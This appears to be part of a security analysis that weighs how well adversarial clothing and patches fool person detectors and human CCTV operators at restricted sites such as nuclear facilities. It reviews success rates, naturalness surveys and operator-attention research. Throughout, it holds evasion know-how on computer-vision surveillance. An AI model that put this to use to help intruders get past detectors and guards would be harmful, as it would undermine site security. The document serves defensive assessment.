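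The wearer would also need to know which detector the site uses. In digital tests, the camouflage computed against Faster R-CNN succeeded 92.22 percent of the time against Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector. The paper gives a success rate of 23.26 percent against YOLOv3, but its supplement lists 28.21 percent for that pattern and 23.26 percent for one computed against a different detector, so one of the two figures for the pattern is probably a mistake. At either rate, YOLOv3 would detect the wearer about three times in four.

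### What 93 people thought of the camouflage

Hu, Chu and colleagues recruited 93 people aged 18 to 57 to judge how natural T-shirts looked. Each person saw eight pictures in random order and rated them from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). All the patterns appeared on the same computer-generated T-shirt, so differences in cut or fit couldn't affect the ratings. The camouflage generated to fool Faster R-CNN averaged 4.89, significantly higher than the other five adversarial patterns. Two T-shirts with ordinary textures averaged 6.08 and 5.05.

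The camouflage scored almost the same as one ordinary texture and more than a point below the other. An ordinary print can evidently score only slightly above 5, so 4.89 is a respectable result. This survey is more useful than the earlier ones because it had more participants and they saw the pattern on clothing.

However, the 93 participants rated only T-shirts, although the team had also made matching trousers. Many people who see nothing odd in a camouflage T-shirt would notice a man in camouflage from neck to ankle, unless he seemed to be a soldier or a hunter. The rating of 4.89 therefore doesn't measure how natural the complete outfit looked. The participants also weren't asked whether they would report the wearer. Later researchers have nevertheless adopted the description. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call the clothes both adversarial and natural-looking.

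### Natural on the street, strange on the site

Camouflage and dog prints are common on the street, but either might break the dress norm at a nuclear site. If everyone in a restricted area wears plain overalls, a large dog print on someone's chest will stand out however realistic it is. Camouflage could be even more suspicious on a site with armed guards, because it might suggest an impostor or a member of a force that isn't supposed to be there. A guard would have good reason to question the wearer.

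Both teams had streets in mind rather than restricted areas. Hu, Kung and colleagues presented their work partly as a way to protect people's privacy from cameras around the world, and filmed their shirt in places such as a living room and a balcony. Hu, Chu and colleagues chose camouflage because people wear it every day. In both studies, "natural" means natural to a member of the public looking at a picture with no particular place in mind.

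This reply is fair, but it also limits what a security manager can conclude from the studies. They make a good case that a designer can compute an effective pattern within a look that the public accepts. It is less clear that a designer could do the same within a particular site's dress norm, and the answer probably depends on how much variation the norm allows. A designer can rearrange the blotches in camouflage, but a pattern strong enough to fool a detector would probably stand out on plain, single-colour overalls. If the site also requires people to wear an issued overall or hi-vis vest over their own clothes, that layer will hide much of any pattern underneath.

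A garment can change its appearance, however. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe one that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until its wearer switches on an adversarial pattern (*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*).

The view is strongest in the parts of a site where people wear their own clothes, such as offices, visitor areas and car parks. Printed clothes are too common there for a guard to question everyone who wears them, so a natural-looking adversarial garment would not stand out.

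## The view that people watching cameras are a weak check on any garment

People can look straight at a scene and fail to notice something very odd in it. The two views described so far disagree about how a guard or operator will judge a strange pattern, but both assume that he notices it. If he often doesn't, a garish garment may get past him almost as easily as a natural-looking one.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from psychology experiments on attention, which did not involve adversarial clothing. This evidence applies more to operators watching screens than to gate staff, who see people up close and often speak to them.

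### The pirate in the alley

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but clearly visible while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people watched a film of two basketball teams and counted one team's passes. Partway through, either a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. More viewers missed the gorilla (56 percent) than the woman (35 percent), even though the gorilla was the stranger figure.

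Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) adapted this experiment to CCTV in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*. They tested 84 infantry soldiers who regularly monitored cameras on duty and 87 civilians who had never done so. Each participant acted as an operator and described anything threatening aloud, as if to a colleague at the scene.

The film showed four people in dark clothes in an alley. They pushed one another about, two of them appeared to buy drugs from a third, and the fourth stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman in light clothes appeared at the back of the scene for nine seconds and looked straight into the camera. In one version she put a suspicious parcel on the ground. In the other she wore a pirate hat and an eye patch, and had a parrot on her shoulder. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about what they had seen. These are the shares who missed her:

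| Participants | Woman with parcel | Woman dressed as pirate |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers with CCTV experience | 61% | 76% |
| Civilians | 50% | 81% |
| Everyone | 55% | 79% |

The woman was easy to see. When the team asked 20 other people to look out for her, all of them found her. The differences between soldiers and civilians were not statistically significant. Participants hadn't simply forgotten her by the time they reached the questionnaire, because even fewer had mentioned her while the film was running.

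In the table, a participant counts as having noticed her only if the description was right, so one who reported a man with a saxophone was counted as a miss. That seems too strict for security purposes, since an operator who gets the description wrong has still reported someone. If any mention of a figure in the background counts, misses on the questionnaire fall to 24 percent for the parcel and 54 percent for the pirate. But an operator has to report someone while watching, and 57 percent of participants said nothing about any such figure during the film.

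The pirate costume was conspicuous and unnatural, which makes it the closest thing in this experiment to a garish garment. Yet more people missed its wearer than missed the same woman in ordinary clothes. Näsholm and colleagues explain this by relevance, since the participants were looking for security threats and a parcel seems more threatening than a pirate costume. If so, operators who know about adversarial clothing might notice a garish pattern more often, because it would be relevant to their task. But more than half the participants failed to report even the parcel correctly.

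The film gave viewers a lot to look at besides the woman. An operator watching a screen is much more likely to notice an intruder crossing an empty yard, with no fight or drug deal to distract them, so the results apply better to a busy entrance or car park. In other ways the task was easier than real work, because participants had one screen with a good picture, while operators often have several with worse ones. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, a review that discusses the experiment, also warns that people in a laboratory are much less likely to recognise an object as a threat.

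The invented intruder from the earlier sections shows how much noticing matters. His chance of getting caught was 0.58 in the garish garment and 0.44 in the natural-looking one, if everyone who looked at him noticed what he was wearing. Suppose instead that only 21 percent of those who look notice him in either garment, as with the pirate. With the other figures unchanged, his chance of getting caught is then

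garish: 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.21) = 0.36

natural-looking: 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.21 × 0.5) = 0.33

The gap between the garments shrinks from 14 percentage points to 3. With nobody watching at all, his chance would be 0.30 in both.

### Does attention collapse after 20 minutes?

People who watch for occasional events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The security industry often states it as a rule that operators become ineffective after about 20 minutes at a monitor. *The Human Ceiling*, a page by the security company Ambient.ai, puts the decline in detection at about 20 minutes and credits a 1948 study by Mackworth and a 1999 American government publication. The company promotes software that monitors video continuously, so it has an interest in the claim. Security Buyer's *Two-speed brains explain CCTV blindness* makes a stronger claim,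 that operators fail to absorb over 90 percent of information after 20 minutes, and attributes it to research that is "quoted extensively on the web".

The 1999 publication is a guide to school security, available from the US Office of Justice Programs. It describes experiments that Sandia National Laboratories ran for the Department of Energy some 20 years earlier, in which people spent several hours a day watching monitors for particular events. According to the guide, most people's attention fell "well below acceptable levels" after 20 minutes. It doesn't give the number of participants, how many events they missed or what level would have been acceptable, and it cites no report of the experiments. The passage also doesn't include the 90 percent figure.

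Mackworth's work is a sounder basis for the general idea, but his tasks were much simpler than watching people on CCTV. Donald (2011), in *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, examined whether the decline in vigilance also occurs in surveillance work. Most of the earlier research she reviewed put the decline at between 20 and 35 minutes. She treated a similar claim, that operators' attention drifts after 15 minutes, as anecdotal because nobody had linked it to how much they detected.

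In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) asked 42 full-time operators and 31 novices to watch a 90-minute video and pick out four types of behaviour. Detection declined over time among the novices and the 13 operators who did surveillance as part of more general control-room work. The 29 specialist operators kept up their performance for the first hour and then improved.

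That result is hard to reconcile with a general collapse after 20 minutes. Individuals also varied considerably. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, which also draws on 42 operators and 31 novices watching a 90-minute video, describes people disengaging from the task and returning to it instead of declining steadily. In the pirate experiment, some participants watched for nearly 43 minutes and others for less than two, and watching longer made no significant difference. Most of the extra footage was monotonous, though, so participants may have relaxed and then paid attention again when the fight began.

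The 20-minute rule is therefore a reasonable warning about monotonous work, but it doesn't describe all operators well. It may also distract from the bigger problem that operators miss many events even when fresh. In the 90-minute test, participants detected only half of the target behaviours, although all were visible and they knew which types to look for. They also raised many false alarms. Replacing operators every 20 minutes might prevent a decline, but it wouldn't do much about events that a fresh operator misses.

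### Rare targets

Observers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated luggage-screening experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, 16 percent when one bag in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

A baggage screener has some control over the picture, whereas a camera operator watches a scene that changes whether or not he has finished looking at it. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) raised this difference in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, when they asked whether airport X-ray work counts as a true vigilance task. The luggage figures therefore can't be used directly as miss rates for CCTV.

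*Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Wooy and colleagues, 2018) reports a study, also from Sandia, in which 58 people each did 1,000 trials of a general detection task, with up to seven seconds per trial. Depending on the group, 1, 10, 100 or 500 of the trials contained a target, and the last trial always did. In the group with a single target, only one of 14 people found it.

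That result comes from only 14 people, so the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as one in three. Nobody in the group with 100 targets found the target in the last trial, which the team could not explain. Even when half the trials contained targets, people found only about half of them, so the task must have been hard for reasons other than rarity.

False alarms were fairly uncommon in all the groups, which suggests that people were reluctant to say a target was there. The team measured this reluctance as response bias, which is how much evidence someone needs before answering yes. Someone with a strong bias towards "no" may see an odd detail and still dismiss it.

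Inattentional blindness mostly concerns things people don't expect, but this kind of reluctance could affect an operator who is already looking for adversarial clothing. If he has seen thousands of harmless shirts and never an adversarial one, he has learned that "harmless" is nearly always the right answer. A garish pattern might still give him enough evidence to act, but a natural-looking one gives him much less. Low prevalence therefore probably helps natural-looking clothing more, and to that extent appearance still matters even if people are poor observers.

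### Whether colour and training help

Bright colours and strong contrasts can attract attention before the observer has decided whether they are relevant, so a garish garment may give its wearer away. Whether it does depends partly on what else the observer is watching. In the basketball film, people following the team in white were less likely to notice the dark gorilla. An operator tracking contractors in hi-vis vests might therefore notice another bright garment more readily than one following staff in dark overalls.

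Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013), in *Defeating Crypsis*, tested how contrast affects camouflage by asking 420 people to find triangular "moths" in photographs of tree bark on a touchscreen. When the markings didn't reach the moth's edge, people found moths with stark black-and-white markings faster than moths with low-contrast ones. But the hardest moths to find had fairly high-contrast markings that reached the edge and broke up the outline, so strong contrast can evidently hide a shape as well as draw attention to it.

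Practice could also help people find hidden targets faster. When Troscianko and colleagues showed four kinds of moth together, participants' search times fell faster for the high-contrast ones, but in two of the other experiments the team found no difference in learning between the kinds. In *On the Hunt*, Hess, Wismer and colleagues (2016) asked 21 students to search forest photographs for a small, slightly distorted patch. Over 192 trials, the students' search time for the smallest patches fell by 48 percent.

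With more training, people can become very good at spotting camouflaged objects. Branch, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets*, tested six people who had learned to tell whether a cluttered picture contained a hidden object, such as a human head among leaves. During training, they were told only whether each answer was right, and they gradually learned what the background normally looked like. Once trained, they could detect the object and point to roughly where it was after seeing a picture for a twentieth of a second.

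This result suggests that guards who have learned how people at their site normally dress may notice clothing that doesn't fit, even if they don't know what an adversarial pattern looks like. But half the pictures in the test contained an object, and the participants knew to look for one. An operator who rarely or never sees an adversarial garment would find it harder to learn and to stay alert.

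Noticing adversarial clothing is also a fundamentally different task from those in camouflage experiments. The moth, the distorted patch and the head all blend into their backgrounds, so they are hard to find. A person in an adversarial garment is in full view, even if the pattern imitates camouflage. The operator can easily see the wearer once he looks, but he has to realise that the clothes deserve a second look. Practice at finding hidden shapes may not help much with that judgement.

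Experience watching cameras also gives mixed results. The specialists in the 90-minute test held up better than the novices, but the soldiers in the pirate experiment had done an estimated average of 250 hours of monitoring and gained no clear benefit from it. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that the soldiers may have learned what to look for in military settings, which would be little help in spotting petty criminals in an alley. They also cite a study in which 83 percent of radiologists examining lung scans missed a picture of a gorilla. None of the untrained participants noticed it, so expertise helped slightly. Training with footage from the operator's own site seems more promising than general CCTV experience.

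Donald inserted pictures into the surveillance video to keep operators alert. Some of the pictures resembled the behaviour the operators were supposed to detect. There were signs that this improved alertness, but it produced no statistically significant improvement in detection.

Software that directs an operator to the right screen avoids much of the problem of watching for long periods. The school security guide is critical of constant monitoring but recommends cameras for jobs such as controlling a locked door, where a signal prompts the operator to look. An adversarial garment can stop a person detector from giving such a signal. Speed and colleagues also warn that automation can leave operators "out of the loop" and less aware of what is happening. An operator who relies on the detector may struggle to notice someone it misses.

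None of these experiments showed anyone an adversarial garment. A direct test would have security staff watch footage from a familiar site without knowing that the test is about clothing. A few people in the footage would wear garish adversarial clothes, natural-looking adversarial clothes or ordinary ones. The main measure would be how often the staff report each wearer while the video is running. If they miss the garish and natural-looking garments about equally often, the pattern's design matters much less to a human observer than either of the first two views implies.

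## Does a natural look still cost strength against the detector?

A natural look may help an intruder get past the guards but make him easier for the software to detect. In the invented example, the natural-looking garment lost all of its advantage once the software's chance of catching the wearer rose from 0.3 to 0.475. The natural-looking patches of 2021 were clearly weaker than the garish Leuven patch, but newer designs have narrowed the gap, and some researchers claim to have closed it.

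### Why the best natural pattern cannot win a fair test

Every natural-looking pattern is also one of the patterns that an unrestricted program could have chosen. Let *A* be the set of all patterns that fit on a given area of cloth, *N* the ones that people would find natural, and S(*p*) the detector's average score for people wearing pattern *p*. Since *N* is part of *A*,

lowest S in *N* ≥ lowest S in *A*

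The best natural-looking pattern therefore can't beat the best unrestricted one, but the two are equally strong if the strongest pattern happens to look natural.

This argument holds for any detector, but it shows only that a natural look cannot add strength. The loss of strength could be large or zero. The argument also assumes that both patterns are tested on the same detector, with the same area of cloth and under the same conditions, and it compares the best patterns that exist. No program finds those, because there are too many patterns to try. A program starts with some pattern, improves it and stops, so a published figure describes the best pattern that one search found.

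Requiring a pattern to look natural can help the search, since the program has fewer numbers to adjust. It also gives the program less freedom to fit accidental details of the photographs used to compute the pattern, which are different from those used to test it. So when a natural-looking pattern beats a garish one in a published test, either the conditions were unequal or the search failed to find the best garish pattern.

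### How natural patterns come out ahead anyway

Guesmi and colleagues adjust the pixels of a patch directly, as the Leuven program did, but add a penalty that grows as the patch departs from a chosen picture, such as a dog. Their natural-looking patch lowered YOLOv3-tiny's AP to 6.54 percent, compared with 8.74 percent for the Leuven patch, but it may have done better only because it was larger. When the team varied the size of its patch, AP was 6.54 percent at the largest of four sizes, 15.44 percent at the next and 58.98 percent at the smallest. The team equates the second-largest size with one from the 2021 study, and at that size its patch would be much weaker than the Leuven patch. However, the paper also gives 6.54 and 15.44 percent as the results without and with creases and other distortions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size.

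In the same paper, Guesmi and colleagues also removed the penalty that kept the patch close to the picture. The patch became noisy and conspicuous, and AP fell to 2.54 percent, well below 8.74 percent. This is one of the fairer comparisons available because the team, detector and method were the same in both cases. By this comparison, the natural look weakened the attack by 4 percentage points of AP.

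Comparing patches made for different detectors can also mislead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) claimed in *DiffPatch* that their natural-looking patches rival or surpass unnatural ones. Against YOLOv4-tiny, their patch had an ASR of 79.1 percent and the Leuven patch 69.0 percent. But they had computed their patch against YOLOv4-tiny, while the Leuven patch was computed against YOLOv2. Of the ten patches they computed against other detectors, nine did worse than the Leuven patch on YOLOv4-tiny.

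T-SEA, a garish patch designed to work against unfamiliar detectors, had more mixed results. The version computed against YOLOv4-tiny succeeded 62.1 percent of the time against YOLOv12s, almost as often as the DiffPatch pattern made for YOLOv12s (63.7 percent). But T-SEA succeeded only 56.8 percent of the time against YOLOv4-tiny itself, so a garish pattern isn't necessarily a strong one.

DiffPatch still involved a trade-off. A second round of optimisation raised the ASR from 75.5 to 79.1 percent, but lowered the patch's similarity to a written description of the original picture from 77.6 to 69.4 percent. Software calculated that similarity, so it is weak evidence of what people would think of the patch. However, the designers also observed that the second round tended to make the patch look less natural.

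Pavlitskaya and colleagues made their own conspicuous patches for comparison, which avoids some of these problems. Their results also show that a patch's strength depends heavily on the search settings. A conspicuous patch made with one setting removed every detection box from a picture, while a patch of the same size made with another hadn't done so after three times as many rounds.

In the paper's main test, the AP for people was 80.3 percent without a patch, 55.2 percent with a plain black square and 28.4 percent with the conspicuous patch. With the natural-looking patches it ranged from 32.0 to 46.0 percent. Compared with the black square, the best natural-looking patch lowered AP about 87 percent as much as the conspicuous patch did, and the worst about a third as much. The abstract describes the two kinds as similar in performance, but the conclusion refers to an "evident trade-off".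 The test used only 45 pictures, with the patch at a fixed place in the image instead of on anyone's clothes, and the natural-looking patches varied in size.

### Letting the program choose the subject

The strongest recent case for natural-looking patches is *Diff-NAT*, which Yan, Zou and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They agree that requiring a patch to look natural restricts the search and weakens the attack. They reduce the restriction by searching a much wider range of natural pictures.

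They use a diffusion model as the image prior. Such a model learns to remove, step by step, random noise added to real pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by a text prompt such as "a dog". Earlier designers kept the prompt fixed and adjusted only the starting noise, so with that prompt they searched only among pictures of dogs.

In Diff-NAT, the program can change the subject as well as the noise. The model represents the word "dog" as a list of numbers, and the program shifts those numbers towards whatever lowers the detector's score, perhaps towards a bird. Yan and colleagues measured an AP against YOLOv3 of 56.53 percent when the program adjusted only the noise, 32.97 percent when it adjusted only the subject, and 22.87 percent when it adjusted both.

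Against YOLOv2, Diff-NAT lowered AP to 4.37 percent, compared with 9.70 percent for the best earlier natural-looking method in the paper. The comparison tables contain no unrestricted patch, so they show progress among natural-looking designs but not the cost of looking natural. A rough estimate is possible because Guesmi and colleagues report the Leuven patch's results on the same 288 test photographs:

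| Detector | Leuven patch, 2019 | Natural-looking patch, 2021 | Diff-NAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13% | 12.06% | 4.37% |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51% | 34.93% | 22.87% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74% | 10.02% | 5.63% |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89% | 22.63% | 13.71% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25% | 8.67% | 9.64% |

On average, the natural-looking patches of 2021 left AP about 8 points higher than the Leuven patch did. For Diff-NAT the gap is just over 1 point, which suggests that most of the loss in strength has gone. But the patches may have differed in size, and the table compares a natural-looking design from 2026 with a garish one from 2019. Diff-NAT beats the Leuven patch against YOLOv3-tiny, but not the 2.54 percent that Guesmi and colleagues reached without a naturalness penalty.

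Diff-NAT's lead over older natural-looking designs is also less certain than it appears. Yan and colleagues report that the 2021 patch cut YOLOv4-tiny's AP to 23.70 percent, but the original study reported 8.67 percent, slightly better than Diff-NAT's 9.64. The 23.70 is probably a mistake, because the two papers give the same figure for that patch against Faster R-CNN.

The team showed patches to 45 people and asked each to pick the four that looked most natural. One Diff-NAT patch got 34 votes, twice as many as any other. It was computed against YOLOv3, where AP was 22.87 percent, so it is not the patch that reached 4.37 percent. The other five Diff-NAT patches got between 12 and 17 votes, about the same as the best rival patches. Participants had to pick four patches even if none looked ordinary, and the choices included no garish patches.

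Yan and colleagues also pasted their patches onto people in 559 CCTV pictures. YOLOv4's AP was 3.45 percent with their patches and 5.87 percent with the 2021 patch, so the older design was already strong on these pictures. For the physical tests, they attached printed squares to volunteers and photographed the volunteers in several places. The paper shows example photographs in which the detector misses the wearer but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how much of the patches' digital effect remains after printing.

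Making a patch look natural weakens it far less than designing it for the wrong detector. The Diff-NAT patch that lowered YOLOv2's AP to 4.37 percent left YOLOv3's at 50.97 percent.

### Camouflage outfits and a chest patch

The most striking claim for patterns that cover a whole outfit comes from *AdvTiles* (August 2026). Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind DiffPatch, build camouflage from small square tiles. The program shapes the blotches in each tile and decides where each tile goes, which gives it finer control than was possible with the 2023 camouflage. Penalties for mismatched colours and outlines at the joins keep the result looking like one continuous fabric.

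The team tested ten detectors and reported an average ASR of 86.2 percent. The detectors included YOLO26, released in 2026, so the problem isn't confined to old software. The tests were digital, with a simulated person placed on street backgrounds. As with the patches, success depended on the detector. A pattern computed against YOLOv8 succeeded 97.2 percent of the time against the FCOS detector, but only 63.2 percent against YOLO26.

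In the main comparison, against YOLOv5, the camouflage had an ASR of 97.5 percent and the Leuven patch 12.6 percent. That seems to show a natural-looking pattern beating a garish one by a huge margin, but the camouflage covered a T-shirt and trousers, while the patch covered a small part of the body. Wang and colleagues also repeated the older patterns over the whole outfit:

| Pattern | ASR as a patch | ASR over the whole outfit |
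|---|---|---|
| Leuven patch, 2019 (garish) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| Natural-looking patch, 2021 | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| T-SEA, 2023 (garish) | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| All-over texture, 2022 (garish) | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvTiles, 2026 (camouflage) | – | 97.5% |

When the camouflage and the garish texture cover the same area, they perform about equally well, because the difference between them is smaller than the variation in the texture's results. The Leuven patch's low score therefore doesn't show that garish patterns are weak.

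Random camouflage succeeded 12.8 percent of the time, about as often as the Leuven patch, so the patch's success rate barely measures the effect of its pattern. At 3 metres, where a camera sees a printed pattern best, the patch succeeded 1.4 percent of the time. At 9 metres it succeeded 28.1 percent of the time, and random camouflage showed a similar rise. A pattern that fools the detector should work better up close, so most of these misses probably happened because the detector struggles with small, distant people. If the patch was still the original, computed against YOLOv2, its failure against YOLOv5 is hardly surprising.

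Wang and colleagues describe their outfits as natural-looking, but the paper reports no survey or other test of naturalness with people. The claim rests on the outfits' resemblance to ordinary camouflage. The team made the clothes, filmed people wearing them, and reports an attack success rate above 90 percent at most viewing angles, whereas the detector almost never missed people in ordinary camouflage. Nobody in the filmed comparison wore a garish adversarial outfit, so it doesn't show whether the natural look weakens the attack.

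### When a box counts as a miss

The rule for counting a miss can make a garment look stronger than it is. Suppose a person fills an area 60 pixels wide and 180 high, and the detector draws a box around him 120 wide and 190 high. The person's area is 10,800 pixels and the box's is 22,800, so the overlap score is 0.47. This is below the usual requirement of 0.5, so the attack counts as successful even though the box contains the whole person.

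Hu, Chu and colleagues explain that researchers adopted such a strict rule because test photographs often show several people close together. Under a lenient rule, the detector might be credited with finding one person when it had found the person next to them. That problem doesn't arise with a single intruder in an empty yard.

The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between garish and natural-looking clothes. In the team's results against Faster R-CNN, the garish 2022 texture slightly outperformed the 2023 camouflage under the usual rule, but the camouflage did much better than the garish texture under the more lenient rules.

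The AdvTiles results may have a similar weakness. The detector correctly found the camouflaged figure in 2.5 percent of 1,216 test pictures, or about 30. Precision averaged 24.8 percent, which implies roughly 90 more person boxes that didn't count as correct. The same calculation gives only about 20 such boxes for the garish texture. Precision varied a lot between runs, so these are rough estimates, and the extra boxes may not all have been near the wearer. But an alarm that responds to any person box would sound for them too, which could easily reverse the camouflage's tiny lead over the texture.

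### From one frame to a whole passage

A person who walks past a camera appears in many frames, and the detector needs to find him in only a few of them, or even one. If it finds him in a share *r* of frames, and each of *n* frames is independent of the others, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The detector's recall on people wearing the T-shirt with the 2021 dog patch was about 24 percent in the shirt's best settings. If frames were independent, the detector would find the wearer at least once in ten frames about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.76¹⁰).

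Real frames are correlated, because the wearer's position, pose and lighting barely change from one to the next. The chance would be only 24 percent if all ten frames were effectively the same picture, and about 42 percent if they were equivalent to two independent frames. The true figure depends on how long the wearer is in view and how much he moves.

A single average across distances is also misleading. In digital tests, the AdvTiles camouflage succeeded 60.8 percent of the time at 9 metres, 71.8 at 7.5, 93.0 at 6, 94.4 at 4.5 and 95.9 at 3. The average is 83 percent, but a wearer walking towards the camera passes through all five distances. If the detector checked one independent frame at each, it would miss him every time in only 37 percent of approaches. It would be most likely to detect him at the longer distances, while there was still time to respond.

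Some published frame counts don't measure how often the garment works. Guesmi and colleagues filmed a man in their T-shirt who sometimes covered the patch with his hand, and reported a "true positive rate" of 92.01 percent, meaning that the patch was visible in that share of the frames where the detector missed him. That figure depends partly on how long he kept the patch covered. A site needs to know how often the detector misses the wearer when the patch is visible. The team's headline figure for physical success is 65 percent.

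These calculations also affect how much a natural look can cost before it stops being worthwhile. If the chances of 0.3 and 0.475 in the invented example apply to a whole passage, the recall per frame that produces them depends on how many independent looks the camera gets:

| Independent looks | Recall for a 0.3 chance | Recall for a 0.475 chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 47.5% | 17.5 points |
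| 2 | 16.3% | 27.5% | 11.2 points |
| 10 | 3.5% | 6.2% | 2.7 points |

With ten independent looks, an increase in recall of less than 3 points would be enough to erase a natural-looking garment's advantage over the garish one. Differences in AP don't translate directly into recall, but a loss of strength that looks negligible in a paper could still matter on a long approach.

### How large the cost is now

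When the designer is free to choose the subject, a natural look now appears to weaken the attack by a few percentage points of AP in digital tests. The difference is 4 points in the direct comparison by Guesmi and colleagues and just over 1 in the rough comparison with Diff-NAT. For whole outfits, the best camouflage and the best garish textures are about equally effective against YOLOv5.

A natural look weakens the attack more when the pattern has to resemble something in particular. Against YOLOv3-tiny, the patch that Guesmi and colleagues made to resemble a dog left AP at 6.54 percent, but one that resembled a cat left it at 42.67 percent. When Yan and colleagues fixed the subject in advance, AP against YOLOv3 was 24.24 percent for a dog and 60.11 percent for a field of sunflowers. A strict dress norm would restrict the choice of pattern further and could make the attack much weaker than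 these figures show, but none of the studies tested that.

In a proper test, one team would compute a garish and a natural-looking pattern for the same garment and detector, putting equal effort into both searches. The same people would then wear each garment, and an ordinary one, past the same cameras at several distances. The team would count any box that revealed the wearer as a detection. It would report how often each garment kept its wearer undetected for a whole passage, as well as the share of frames in which it did so. None of the studies discussed here did all of this, so the difference of a few points is still an estimate from pasted patches and simulated people.

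## Do naturalness ratings predict a guard's suspicion?

Naturalness ratings measure how natural volunteers think a pattern looks, whereas a guard has to decide whether to stop the person wearing it. Whether he recognizes the person may matter more to that decision than how natural the shirt looks. The ratings would still be useful to a security manager if they predicted the guard's decision, but none of the studies discussed here tested whether they do.

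Many designers don't collect naturalness ratings. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looked at 48 papers on attacks that use real objects. Twenty claimed that their attack looked natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

### What the surveys asked

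*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) used the simplest kind of survey, a yes-or-no vote. On a crowdsourcing website, 130 people looked at altered pictures one at a time and marked each as "natural and realistic" or not. They marked pictures made with the paper's method as natural 80.7 percent of the time, pictures with faint changes 77.3 percent of the time, and pictures with a conspicuous patch 19.0 percent of the time. Every picture was an attack, so it is unclear how close 80.7 percent is to the score an unaltered photograph would get.

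A scale captures finer differences. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), 106 participants scored painted cars from 1 to 10. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated traffic signs with simulated damage. They saw the signs in random order and didn't know which method had produced each one, so they couldn't favour the team's design. In the 2021 and Diff-NAT surveys, people instead ranked patches or picked the most natural ones from a set, which always produces a winner, even if every patch looks strange.

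None of these questions mentions a guard, a workplace or a reason to be suspicious. Someone who marks a dog patch as unnatural may only mean that the dog's ear is badly drawn, which is little help in predicting whether he would report a man wearing the patch.

The instructions and the other pictures in a survey can also change the result considerably. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, used a diffusion model to make patches against person detectors and recruited 114 people to judge them. The participants first saw examples of what the team meant by a naturalistic patch, then marked a series of pictures as natural or unnatural. The vote counts below are worked out from the published percentages:

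| Picture | Share who called it natural | Votes out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Leuven patch, 2019 | 2.63% | 3 |
| Patch derived from a cartoon, 2021 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Natural-looking patch, 2021 | 14.03% | 16 |
| New patch by Lin and colleagues | 69.29% | 79 |
| Real photograph | 99.99% | 114 |

One vote out of 114 is worth 0.88 percent, so the 0.01 and 99.99 presumably stand for nobody and everybody.

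The 14 percent is surprising because in the 2021 designers' own survey, at least two thirds of participants voted for each of their two patches. The later survey may have used a different patch by the same team, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. People who have just seen a definition of "naturalistic", and who have better pictures to compare, will probably judge an older patch more harshly. A naturalness score from one survey therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, let alone to predict a guard's suspicion.

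In a second test, participants saw a new patch beside one from 2021 and chose the more natural one. Between 64 and 93 percent chose the new patch, depending on which detector the patches had been computed for. In a third test, participants ranked three pictures at a time, and some placed a generated patch above a real photograph. That would be an odd mistake if they took "natural" to mean "free of any sign of tampering", so they may have been judging which picture they liked better. Lin and colleagues also printed patches on T-shirts, but participants judged the patches as pictures, not as clothing on a person.

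### 2,688 pictures of cars

The most thorough study of naturalness ratings is about cars. Li and colleagues used a driving simulator to build the Physical Attack Naturalness dataset, which has 2,688 images of cars with varied lighting, backgrounds, distances and viewing angles. The cars have seven finishes: an ordinary one, one with a harmless painted picture, and five adversarial camouflages. The team recruited 126 people on a university campus, with an average age of 22. Each participant viewed 320 images on a 16-inch screen, for 2.5 seconds each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. After each image, they rated its naturalness from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

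According to the *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness*, participants had to consider whether the picture was "natural and beautiful". A low rating is hard to interpret because it could mean that the picture looked unnatural or that it looked unattractive, and beauty has little to do with a guard's job.

The ordinary car averaged 3.93 for naturalness, the harmless painted car 2.85, and the five adversarial camouflages between 2.13 and 2.77. The harmless picture lowered the rating by 1.08 points, and the most natural-looking camouflage scored only 0.08 points below the painted car. Participants seem to have given lower ratings mainly because a car was decorated, whether or not the decoration was an attack. A guard who stopped every car that looked as odd as the most natural-looking camouflage would also stop many harmless painted cars.

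Naturalness ratings depended heavily on viewing conditions. They were higher in good light, at longer distances and from certain angles, and choosing favourable conditions raised them by up to 34.73 percent. One camouflage rated better than another overall but worse at 10 metres, so a team that tested only one distance could have ranked the two wrongly by accident. The background, either a crossroads or a car park, made no significant difference.

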